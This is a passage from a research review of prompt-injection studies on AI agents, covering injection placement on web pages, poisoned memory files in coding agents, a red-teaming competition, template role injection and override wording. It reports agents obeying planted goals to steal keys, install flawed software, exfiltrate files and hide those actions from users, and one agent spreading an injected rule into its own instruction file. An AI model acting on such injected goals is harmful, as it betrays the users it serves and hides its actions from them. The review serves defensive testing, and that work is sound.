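Attackers can write in several places on a web page, and agents attend to some more than others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put injections into copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked on something that led to the attacker's site, which happened in 25% of runs across six models.

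On the LinkedIn copy, they compared four places for the injection. The user asked the agent about a job candidate, either telling it to look in the About section of the candidate's profile or not saying where to look.

| Model | User's request | Random post in feed | Candidate's post | Recommendations | About section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Names About | 0% | 3% | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Names no section | 1% | 5% | 12% | 27% |
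| DeepSeek-R1 | Names About | 2% | 7% | 20% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Names no section | 4% | 8% | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Names About | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Names no section | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Injections in feed posts had little effect on any model. The About section worked best in five of the six rows, the exception being DeepSeek-R1 when the request named no section, where Recommendations did better. A summary table in the same paper gives 52% and 59% for the About section. Those can't be averages of the per-model rates, which never exceed 30%, so the per-model rates are safer to use.

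The user's request explains part of this pattern. When the request named the About section, injections there succeeded more often against all three models, and injections in Recommendations succeeded less often against the two models that had ever fallen for one there. An attacker therefore has an advantage if they can guess which part of a page people will ask about, which for a laptop might be the specifications or the summary of reviews. Visual prominence can't explain the pattern, because the agents received a text outline of the page's elements, with no picture.

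Korgul and colleagues also compared buttons with links. In the full benchmark, buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successful attacks, about three and a half times as many as links. But each task used only one of the two, so differences between tasks could have contributed. The ratio was larger in a controlled test on one Gmail task with 35 matched pairs of injections. Buttons worked 46% of the time and links 6% with both GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rates were 66% and 9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using a button changes the form of the request rather than its location, but it matters for testing placement because some parts of a page can hold a button and others only text.

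Moving an injection can also change how well its wording fits the surrounding text. When Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to a fifth of an injection's text to mention the user's task, average success across six models rose from 3% to 19% on a calendar task and from 7% to 17% on a food delivery task. These were the two tasks they considered most vulnerable, with only 35 injections per model on each, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. A sentence about "this laptop" would fit a product review but look odd in a calendar entry, and a tester might mistake the effect of that poor fit for an effect of the calendar.

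The gap between parts of an input can be even wider in a form with fixed fields. Khan and P added instructions either to the text that Laya had to classify or to the description of one of its options. Commands in the text to choose a particular option worked about 50% to 59% of the time on the original model, while instructions added to a description worked about 2% of the time. Developers usually write the descriptions, so under the authority tiers described earlier, instructions there should work more often than those in the text. Laya seems to match the text against the options' names and largely ignore their descriptions.

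### Memory files

Some injections reach the model through files that an agent keeps between sessions. Gadgil and colleagues put harmful rules directly into the memory files of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. Their early attempts to make an agent copy a rule into its memory from outside material had not easily succeeded.

The harness loads the main instruction file automatically at the start of every session. The agent reads the other two files, one of coding preferences and one of general behaviour rules, only if it follows a pointer to them. Each goal had its own file, and each cell in the table comes from ten trials in a single session.

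| Model | Steal a login key (main instruction file) | Install a flawed program (coding preferences) | Recommend a credit card (general behaviour rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Gadgil and colleagues put each rule in the file where it would look most natural, so the goal and the file always changed together. They warn that the rates are therefore not comparable across goals. The table doesn't show that Opus resists advertising but not unsafe software, or that coding preferences are the most dangerous file. Rates within a column can still be compared across models, though the Claude and GPT models ran in different harnesses, and ten trials give only a rough rate.

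Some individual runs suggest that the choice of file did matter. When Opus refused to recommend the card, its stated reasons were that a finance rule didn't belong in a file of general behaviour and that the rule contradicted a brand-neutrality rule in another file. The same rule might have worked better among the user's finance notes, but Gadgil and colleagues didn't test this. They also caution that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

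Agents can also spread an injection themselves. In one case, instead of installing the flawed program, GPT-5.2 copied the instruction from the coding preferences into the main instruction file, where every later session would load it. It then advised the user to install the program. When the researchers repeated the key-stealing test over several sessions, its success rate with Haiku rose from 60% in the first attack session to 100% in the second. By then Haiku had already written the harmful code into one of the project's files, which the researchers think made the rule look like established practice.

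Nearby injections can interfere with one another. On Opus, the rule about the flawed program worked in seven of ten trials both when it came first and when it followed the credit card rule, but it never worked after the key-stealing rule. On GPT-5.5, the key-stealing rule also reduced its successes from five in ten to none. An obvious attack may lead a model to treat everything else in the workspace as suspect, so a tester who plants several injections at once can't treat their results as independent.

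### Memory that the model writes and memory that a manager writes

Assistants save memories in two main ways. In some systems, the model decides what to save and calls a tool to save it. In others, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation after the assistant has replied and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues tested both in their false-memory experiment and found that attacks succeeded less often against the memory manager. The table gives write rates for their 500 answer goals with no defence, under their strongest attack and a simpler one that puts the injected goal inside a fake user review.

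| Model | Strongest attack, model saves | Strongest attack, manager saves | Fake review, model saves | Fake review, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 62.4% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 62.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 79.0% | 5.4% |

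This is a much cleaner comparison of channels than the comparison between memory files, because both versions use the same goals and documents. With the strongest attack, the manager reduced the write rate by 10 to 51 percentage points. With the fake review, the manager made three very vulnerable models look almost as safe as the GPT models. For goals that need an action, the reduction ranged from 1 percentage point for Claude to 45 for GPT-5.5.

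The assistant still affects the success rate when a manager is involved. In the managed version, the strongest attack planted 86% of the goals with DeepSeek and 14% with Claude. The manager works from a conversation that includes the assistant's reply, so it may matter whether the reply repeats the false claim or warns about it. Because the write rate in such a system depends on both the assistant and the manager, a test report should name both.

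A manager can also decide which memories the model sees later. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, it retrieved 90% to 95% of the planted answer goals when the new conversation was on the same topic, and 3% to 8% when it wasn't. For action goals, the ranges were 94% to 98% and 13% to 18%. Some assistants show the model every stored memory, which removes this filter. Other features of the harness, such as how it displays documents, also affect the write rate.

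### Varying placement without varying the goal

Measuring the effect of placement requires testing the same goal, in the same words, in several places. The simplest design tests every goal in every place. Gadgil and colleagues' experiment had three goals and three files, so this design would have taken nine combinations and 90 trials per model instead of 30. It would have shown whether Opus ignores credit card rules in all three files or only where they look out of place.

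A full cross can become expensive. A cheaper option is to rotate the goals through the places, using a different order for each group of pages:

| Pages | Top | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Brand | Belief | Action |
| 61–120 | Belief | Action | Brand |
| 121–180 | Action | Brand | Belief |

The tester runs each page three times, with one injection per run, for 540 runs instead of 1,620. Every goal appears equally often in every place. This design gives a clear answer only if moving an injection has roughly the same effect on every goal. That assumption is doubtful for memory, because the kinds of goal that Claude saved most readily were different when a manager took over the saving. A small test of every combination of goal and place on one model can show whether the design is reliable.

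The injection's wording has to suit every place it is tested, or moving it will also change how well it fits the surrounding text. A sentence addressed to any AI system that reads the page can go in a review, a comment or a profile, but it will be less natural in a memory file, which usually holds notes about the user. If the tester rewords it for one channel, the result measures the combined effect of the channel and the new wording. Wording alone can have a large effect. With the injection fixed at depth 1, Rashidi got success rates from 25% for a plainly worded instruction to 75% for one that assigned the agent a new role, though with only 20 trials each.

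The host page can also affect whether an injection succeeds. A laptop review is on topic for a goal about a brand but off topic for one about school hours, so testing both goals on it would favour the brand goal. A tester can avoid this by using a student magazine with an article on each subject, asking a question about each, and swapping the order of the articles half the time. The pages should also be the same length and in the same language. Khan and P's further-trained model followed English injections more often in their set of non-English texts than in their main test sets, although those sets also differed in other ways.

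Khan and P found that a model gave 17% fewer correct answers when 100 words of neutral boilerplate followed the text. A useful control, alongside the clean run, is therefore a harmless sentence of the same length as the injection, placed in each position. If the Alder rises only when the added sentence mentions it, the extra length isn't the cause.

Testers should record whether an agent opened the material containing the injection, and report that rate separately from how often it obeyed. Comparing only the trials in which the agent opened the material isn't enough, because tasks that lead an agent to a third tool may differ from those that end after the first. Rerunning the same tasks with the injected material given directly to the agent removes that difference. The ordinary run then measures how often the agent encounters the injection in normal use, and the second run measures how it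 responds.

A test with few trials per position can miss even large effects of placement. With 20 separate trials per position and success rates near 50%, a difference must be at least about 40 percentage points for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a rise from 45% to 60% with the same probability takes about 170 trials per position. Pairing the results by question, as in the Alder test, usually reduces that number.

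## How models differ

Models differ a great deal in how readily they adopt an injected goal, and some families do well in several tests. But the success rate also depends on the attacks, the goal and the harness. If two assistants read the same laptop review with the same hidden instruction and only one recommends the Alder, the other isn't necessarily the safer model.

### A competition against 13 models

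The largest comparison is *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which the security company Gray Swan published in March 2026 with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. With duplicates removed, 8,648 of their 271,588 attempts on 13 models succeeded (3.2%).

Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a code comment or a sidebar advert. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the reply to the user. In one, the user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

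Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) were near the low end, and Kimi K2 (4.8%) was near the middle. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models faced a similar number of people, so uneven effort is unlikely to explain the order. But the attackers had the unusual advantages of seeing the whole conversation and knowing exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also had vendors turn off any separate filters.

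The requirement to hide the action made the gap between models look larger. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the conditions in about 53% of those. Opus's reply met them in only 24% of the attempts where it took the action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. Gemini was therefore about eight times as vulnerable as Opus when only the action is counted, compared with seventeen times when the reply must also meet the conditions.

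The organisers also compared attack success rates with each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. The organisers concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their attack success rates were quite different.

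With only 13 models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. A fairly strong link between capability and robustness is still possible, and within the Claude family the more capable models were more robust. The evidence about families is also limited, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had more than one model in the competition.

### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

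The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model in the competition and two others. The table shows how well the attacks transferred, grouped by the model they had originally succeeded against.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12% to 69% |
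| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on many others, but attacks that beat vulnerable models rarely worked on robust ones. A tester will therefore learn little about a robust model by reusing attacks that beat a vulnerable one. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

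The organisers think that the attacks that beat robust models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. But these attacks may also transfer well because of the scenarios they came from. Only 44 of the rerun attacks had beaten Opus, and Opus had failed in only about a third of the scenarios. If every model is easy to attack in those scenarios, the attacks would transfer well even if their wording were no more effective than that of other attacks. Comparing them with other attacks from the same scenarios would help to separate the two explanations.

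A single success also doesn't prove that an attack is reliable. The competition ran each attack only once. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, many had a success rate of at least 50% but well below 100%.

The reruns for each model included the attacks that had already succeeded against it, which makes the totals harder to compare. Attacks on Opus succeeded 2.5% of the time overall, or about 67 times, and at least 22 of those successes must have come from the 44 attacks that had already worked. Without those 44, the rate would be at most 1.7%.

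Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, was probably a good deal more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rate of 16% compared with 45%. The comparison favours the newer model, because some of the attacks had been chosen for beating the older one. But the organisers took at most nine attacks per scenario from each model, so at most 369 of the 2,679 had been chosen for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked again, the older model's rate on the rest would still have been about 36%.

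### Newer models are not always safer

Rashidi's *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (June 2026) found no such improvement among three OpenAI models. The study looked at applications that build prompts from a template with a slot for outside text, such as a support ticket. Handlebars, a common template language, can insert that text unchanged or "escape" it by replacing certain characters with codes. Rashidi's injections imitated the markers that separate one speaker's message from another's. Escaping breaks some styles of marker but not others.

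The 16 scenarios included customer support, translation and code review. In each, one injected goal was to print a meaningless marker word, and the other was to reveal a secret that the developer had told the model to protect. Neither the marker words nor the secrets appeared in the baseline runs, which had no injection.

| Model | Marker word, text unchanged | Marker word, text escaped | Secret, text unchanged | Secret, text escaped |
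|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 mini was as easy to redirect as GPT-3.5 Turbo, though it is about two years newer. GPT-4o mini, released between them, was harder to redirect than either. Haiku, the only model that resisted, is the newest of the four, so release date may still matter. But Haiku is also the only model from outside OpenAI, so the results can't separate the effect of the maker from the effect of the release date.

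Each percentage comes from 336 trials, but those are three almost identical runs of 112 prompts. This is enough to establish the large gap between Haiku and the OpenAI models, but not to rank GPT-3.5 Turbo against GPT-4.1 mini.

The prompt format mattered as much as the choice of OpenAI model. Even with no escaping, the success rate for the marker word on GPT-4o mini ranged from 15% to 100% depending on the style of the markers. Rashidi also put the developer's instructions and the outside text in a single user message, as some applications do, so the model couldn't use message roles to tell which instructions had more authority. An application that keeps its instructions in the system prompt might get different results from the same models.

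### The same model in another vendor's harness

In their experiment on false memories, Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether a model's susceptibility changes with the software around it. In the main version, each model ran in a set-up based as far as possible on its own maker's product. Under the strongest attack, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the injected answer goals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%.

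They then swapped the set-ups. GPT-5.5 still saved nearly everything in the GPT-style set-up, but it saved less in the Claude-style and Gemini-style ones. The set-ups differed in how they displayed documents, how the memory tool worked and which text they treated as trusted. GPT-5.5's near-total failure was therefore partly due to the set-up.

Claude's results suggest that the model matters too. Claude was comparatively resistant to action goals, such as a standing rule to upload the user's files somewhere, even in set-ups more permissive than its own. Pulipaka and colleagues think this may come from its safety training. The finding covers only action goals, so it doesn't show that Claude would be equally hard to persuade that the student prefers Alder laptops.

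A harness can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a tester measures write rates for two models in both of their harnesses.

| | Model A's harness | Model B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 45% | 15% |

Most of the apparent difference between the models comes from the harness, the software around them. When each model runs in its own harness, the rates are 60% and 15%, a gap of 45 percentage points. When both run in the same harness, the gap is 15 or 5 points, depending on which harness they share.

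The more useful comparison depends on who needs the result. A student choosing between two finished assistants should compare each model in its own harness, because that is how she will use them. A company building its own shopping assistant should compare both models in the company's harness.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the real websites. The attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. This shows that the failures were not just a product of the laboratory set-up, and that an attack that gets past Claude once may do so quite reliably. Claude is not necessarily as easy to attack as ChatGPT, because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked, and far fewer had worked on Claude.

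### Open refusal and silent neglect

Two models with the same write rate can differ in whether they tell the user about an injection. Pulipaka and colleagues found that when an injection failed, Claude more often refused it openly, while the other models more often ignored it without comment. In the laptop case, an assistant that refuses openly might tell the student that one review contained an instruction to favour Alder, which it disregarded. If the assistant ignores the instruction without comment, the student still gets a fair comparison but never learns about the instruction.

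If the model openly refuses to follow the injection, the student learns that the page contains one. She can then avoid the page, report it or read its other claims more sceptically. If the model silently ignores the injection, she still gets a good answer, but she may later give the same page to an assistant that follows it. She also can't tell whether the model noticed the injection or just happened not to act on it.

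Testers have the same difficulty with silent failures, whereas an open refusal proves that the model noticed the injection. The injection can still influence the answer, though. In Paeng's earbud test, Opus identified the injection and then marked the brand down.

A short warning followed by the comparison informs the student without refusing legitimate work. A test should record whether the model followed the injection and whether it told the user, as two separate results:

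| | The reply mentions the injection | The reply doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant favours the Alder because of it | The student has a warning but still gets slanted advice | The student gets slanted advice and no warning |
| The assistant compares the laptops fairly | Open refusal | Silent neglect |

The competition provides some evidence about the top row. When the Claude models took a harmful action, the more robust ones were less likely to meet the conditions for hiding it, at 42% for Haiku, 37% for Sonnet and 24% for Opus. Amazon's two models showed the opposite pattern, at 38% for the more robust one and 33% for the other. How readily a model obeys an injection therefore seems partly separate from how much it reveals afterwards.

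### What the makers' own tests report

AI companies describe how they tested a model before release in documents called system cards, many of which now cover prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on it in Anthropic's November card for those two models, and OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has one. Results for other recent models show what companies measure in these tests.

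Anthropic's results have improved quickly. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test in the document.

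OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol failed far more often on indirect injection, the kind in the laptop review. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol and 2.94% to 3.32% of the time on two other versions of GPT-5.6. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the two indirect tests were equally hard, its failure rate of 2.87% is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

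Less evidence is available on Google's Gemini 4. The security company PromptArmor describes its own *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on one version, Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the model is almost immune, because other benchmarks may have used attacks that were too old or too simple. The real-web injections in *BrowseSafe++* had this problem until the researchers revised them.

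None of these figures measures how often an injection makes a model promote a brand or slant a political answer. PromptArmor's attackers, for example, try to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. Some cards include political tests, but these measure other things. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts when nobody was attacking it. The company also tested how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign. That test measures how well the model can help a campaigner manipulate others, rather than how easily an injection can manipulate the model.

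### Why rankings disagree

Results for the same model can vary widely between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack in Rashidi's template study and 98.7% of attempts in the competition. But revised attacks in *BrowseSafe++* eventually succeeded against it on 79% of tasks, and it installed a flawed program in all ten trials when Gadgil and colleagues put the instruction in its memory files.

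Much of that difference could come from the number of attempts. The competition's 1.3% is a rate per attempt, while *BrowseSafe++* allowed up to 64 attempts per task. If attempts were independent, a 1.3% chance per attempt would give a 57% chance of at least one success in 64.

Repeated attempts usually add less than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat, citing an Anthropic system card from February 2026, reported that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after about eight. With safeguards turned on, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%, so a table that mixes protected and unprotected models can rank them in the wrong order.

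How vulnerable a model appears also depends on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the competition's main results.

How models rank can depend on the source of the attacks. In the live competition, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers reran the fixed set of attacks, those attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). Live attackers can adapt to each model, whereas results on a fixed set depend on which models its attacks were developed against.

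Models also have different weak points. Most did worst in the scenarios with ordinary tools, but Gemini did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen (16.2%, compared with 8.9% with tools), and Opus did slightly worse on screen. Leaving out the eight screen scenarios would make Gemini look much safer. The kind of goal can matter just as much. GPT-5.4 used planted opinions and preferences less than the other models did, but it often acted on planted rules.

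A model's settings can also affect its rank. Most models in the competition ran without thinking, which is written reasoning before a reply. In the reruns, attacks succeeded on Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it. Users who leave thinking on may therefore see different results from the competition's, but one model is too few to show how thinking would affect others.

Some differences between models are too small to mean anything. The Decoder gives Gray Swan benchmark rates of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, a gap that could easily be chance. A tester would need about 5,700 independent trials per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing even true rates of 2.0% and 2.8%. In its card for the pair, Anthropic treats Mythos's results as also applying to Fable, and Mowshowitz describes the later 5.2 versions as one underlying model with different safeguards.

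To compare two models on the Alder instruction, a tester should give both the same questions and pages in the same harness, with the same number of attempts. Fixed injections should come from more than one source, so that neither model faces only attacks developed against it. If the tester also revises the injections, they should put equal effort into attacking each model. Running both models in a second harness would show whether the same model is still safer.

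## Why models adopt some redirections more readily than others

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved to its memory few of the harmful action goals that Pulipaka and colleagues injected. But when such a goal was already there, the model usually acted on it in related tasks. A good explanation of why models adopt some goals more readily than others has to account for both results.

A model may follow an injected goal because it looks like part of the user's task, because it looks harmless, because it seems to come from someone entitled to give instructions, or because the attacker kept revising the injection until it worked. These are the main possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

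### The goal fits the user's task

Suppose an attacker has planted a note in an assistant's memory saying that a student prefers Alder laptops. If she asks which laptop to buy, using the note seems helpful, and the assistant doesn't have to choose between her request and the attacker's. This would explain why models used planted memories much more often in conversations on the same topic as the memory.

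The effect of topic may partly reflect a lack of opportunity, because a note about laptops can't easily affect a conversation about bread, even if the model treats the note as fully reliable. The action goals provide a rough check. Many of them could apply to almost any task, yet agents followed them far less often in unrelated tasks than in related ones, so a lack of opportunity probably isn't the whole explanation.

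A better test keeps the injected goal the same and changes how it relates to the user's task. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes matched cases in which an agent rejected an action that openly replaced its task but accepted the same action when it was presented as a step supporting that task. These cases illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

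Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, an email to somebody outside the organisation. Nobody in the thread falsely claimed that the user had approved the email. GPT-5.2 sent it in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside emails needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the agents extended the user's permission from one request to the other. To confirm this, they would also need to test the unauthorised request by itself.

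If fit matters, models should adopt the same goal less readily when it is unrelated to the task. Merely calling the goal relevant seems to have little effect. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a model that writes no text but chooses from a fixed list of actions and gives each a probability. Introducing the injected request as "directly related" rather than neutrally raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.003, less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. This is only weak evidence that fit doesn't matter, because an order to transfer money is still unrelated to the user's request even when labeled as related.

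### The harm is easy to see

Safety training gives a model reasons to refuse theft or sabotage, but no obvious reason to refuse a note about a favourite laptop. The clearest evidence comes from runs without an injection, in which Pulipaka and colleagues asked models directly to save each goal. Claude refused far more of the harmful rules than of the claims about brands, beliefs and personal facts. The user made both kinds of request, so apparent authority can't explain the difference.

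However, Claude accounts for most of this effect. On average, the six models refused 12% of action goals and 10% of answer goals, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused many more answer goals than action goals. Each company's training may therefore affect what its model treats as visible harm.

Failed injections give similar evidence for three of the models. When Claude saved nothing, it openly refused in 42% of cases with an answer goal and 61% with an action goal. The open refusal rate also rose from 3% to 15% for Kimi K2.6 and from 2% to 15% for DeepSeek, but hardly changed for Gemini or the two GPT models.

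The obvious harm in data theft may make it harder to plant as a goal, but it doesn't seem to make models less likely to act on it afterwards. Averaged over the six models, and pooling all attacks and defences, models wrote data-theft rules to memory 18% of the time and rules for sabotaging the user's work 24% of the time. Agents then used 56% of the stored data-theft rules and 42% of the stored sabotage rules, and data theft was the most used category in every model. With only about 50 goals in each category, the difference in use could be chance, but there is no sign that models resist data theft more than sabotage once the rule is in memory.

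### The text seems to come from the user

Models partly infer who wrote a passage from how it sounds. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on identical passages inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they put ordinary user messages inside the markers for tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

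Researchers hid one data-theft command in web pages, using 212 different framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command registered as least like user text to 70% in the group where it registered as most like user text. The relationship held after they controlled for which speaker the framing named. All the attempts had the same goal, so they don't show whether apparent authority matters as much for a brand recommendation.

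A separate jailbreak test gives stronger evidence that style itself has an effect. Ye and colleagues wrote fabricated reasoning that resembled the model's own and added it to harmful requests. When they rewrote the same argument in a different style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

A stranger's claim that the user has approved something is less effective. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version said that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54% of the first version and 50% of the second, so the false claim of permission added only four percentage points.

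Attackers also try to assert authority by ordering a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Wu and Lim tested this on Jev with 510 cases, pairing each of 30 attacker goals with each of 17 user tasks. They ran each version of the request five times per case.

| Version of the injected request | Change in average probability of the attacker's action | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Reference | 2.0% |
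| Marked as important | −0.006 | 2.2% |
| Reworded conversationally | −0.006 | 1.3% |
| With an order to disregard earlier instructions | −0.032 | 0% |

The plain request raised the average probability by about 0.043 over clean text, and the override language removed roughly three quarters of that increase. The fall in the success rate is less informative, because every success with the plain request involved the same goal, to call out the emergency services. Excluding that goal, the override language still lowered the average probability by 0.020.

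These results may not apply to models that write text. Wu and Lim note that the same override language had strengthened attacks on some text-generating agents. With GPT-4o mini, Rashidi got 12 successes in 20 trials using urgent, official-sounding wording and 5 in 20 using plain wording, a difference that just misses statistical significance (p = 0.054). The results may conflict because an override command both asserts authority and resembles a familiar attack. Whether it helps the attacker would depend on which of these affects the model more.

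### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

If agents judge requests by apparent authority, better authentication might seem to solve the problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that it can't do so completely. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be proper in one setting and improper in another. Their argument has four premises:

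1. Some outside text should change what an agent does. If an email requesting a travel refund truthfully says that the department head has approved it, an agent that ignores the approval fails at its job.
2. Whether an action is appropriate depends on circumstances such as who is asking, whose data is involved and what the user has authorised. An agent can't verify all of these.
3. An attacker can describe those circumstances falsely in text that looks the same as a true description.
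4. An agent that has exactly the same information in two situations must act with the same probability in both.

Call that probability p. In the attack, acting is the mistake, so the agent errs with probability p. In the honest case, refusing is the mistake, so it errs with probability 1 − p. Therefore

$$p+(1-p)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \max(p,\,1-p)\ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For any such pair of situations, the agent makes at least one of the two mistakes half the time or more. An agent that always refuses resists the attack but also never helps in the honest case.

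The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the third premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. They also say that a trusted check can tell the two situations apart. For example, an agent could ask the user or look up the approval in the company's records. They reply that attackers can invent endless circumstances, while each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an agent working alone on varied tasks, but much less so for one with a narrow job and good records. The theorem also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A human clerk with the same email would face the same dilemma.

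It applies more directly to false facts than to commands. The assistant may have no way to check a page's claim that the Alder's battery lasts fourteen hours, but it can ignore an instruction to recommend the Alder without losing any legitimate information.

Their main experiment tests whether false context can persuade an agent in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the email assistant, and another copy of the same model wrote the attacks. The user never authorised a reply. Emails from the original collection got a reply in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. When the attacker could revise its emails over three separate runs of up to 15 attempts each, it succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Many of the successful emails made permission to reply look like the user's own words, and the assistant treated it as a real instruction. Without further revision, the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2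 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%), so repeated attempts alone can't explain the result.

However, the experiment made the third premise easier to satisfy, because the system prompt told the assistant to act without asking the user, which ruled out the simplest check. Sending a reply is also a mild action, so the 96.7% doesn't show that the same approach would get Claude to steal data.

### The attacker makes more effort

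A weak attack may succeed only with the easiest goals and a strong one with nearly all of them, in which case differences between goals should shrink as attacks improve. To test this, the next table compares two attacks on models that save their own memories. It gives write rates for the simple fake-review attack, then the gap between answer and action goals under both attacks.

| Model | Answer goals, fake review | Action goals, fake review | Gap, fake review | Gap, strongest attack |
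|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.5% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | 58 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 37.0% | 25 points | 22 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 42.5% | 20 points | 14 points |
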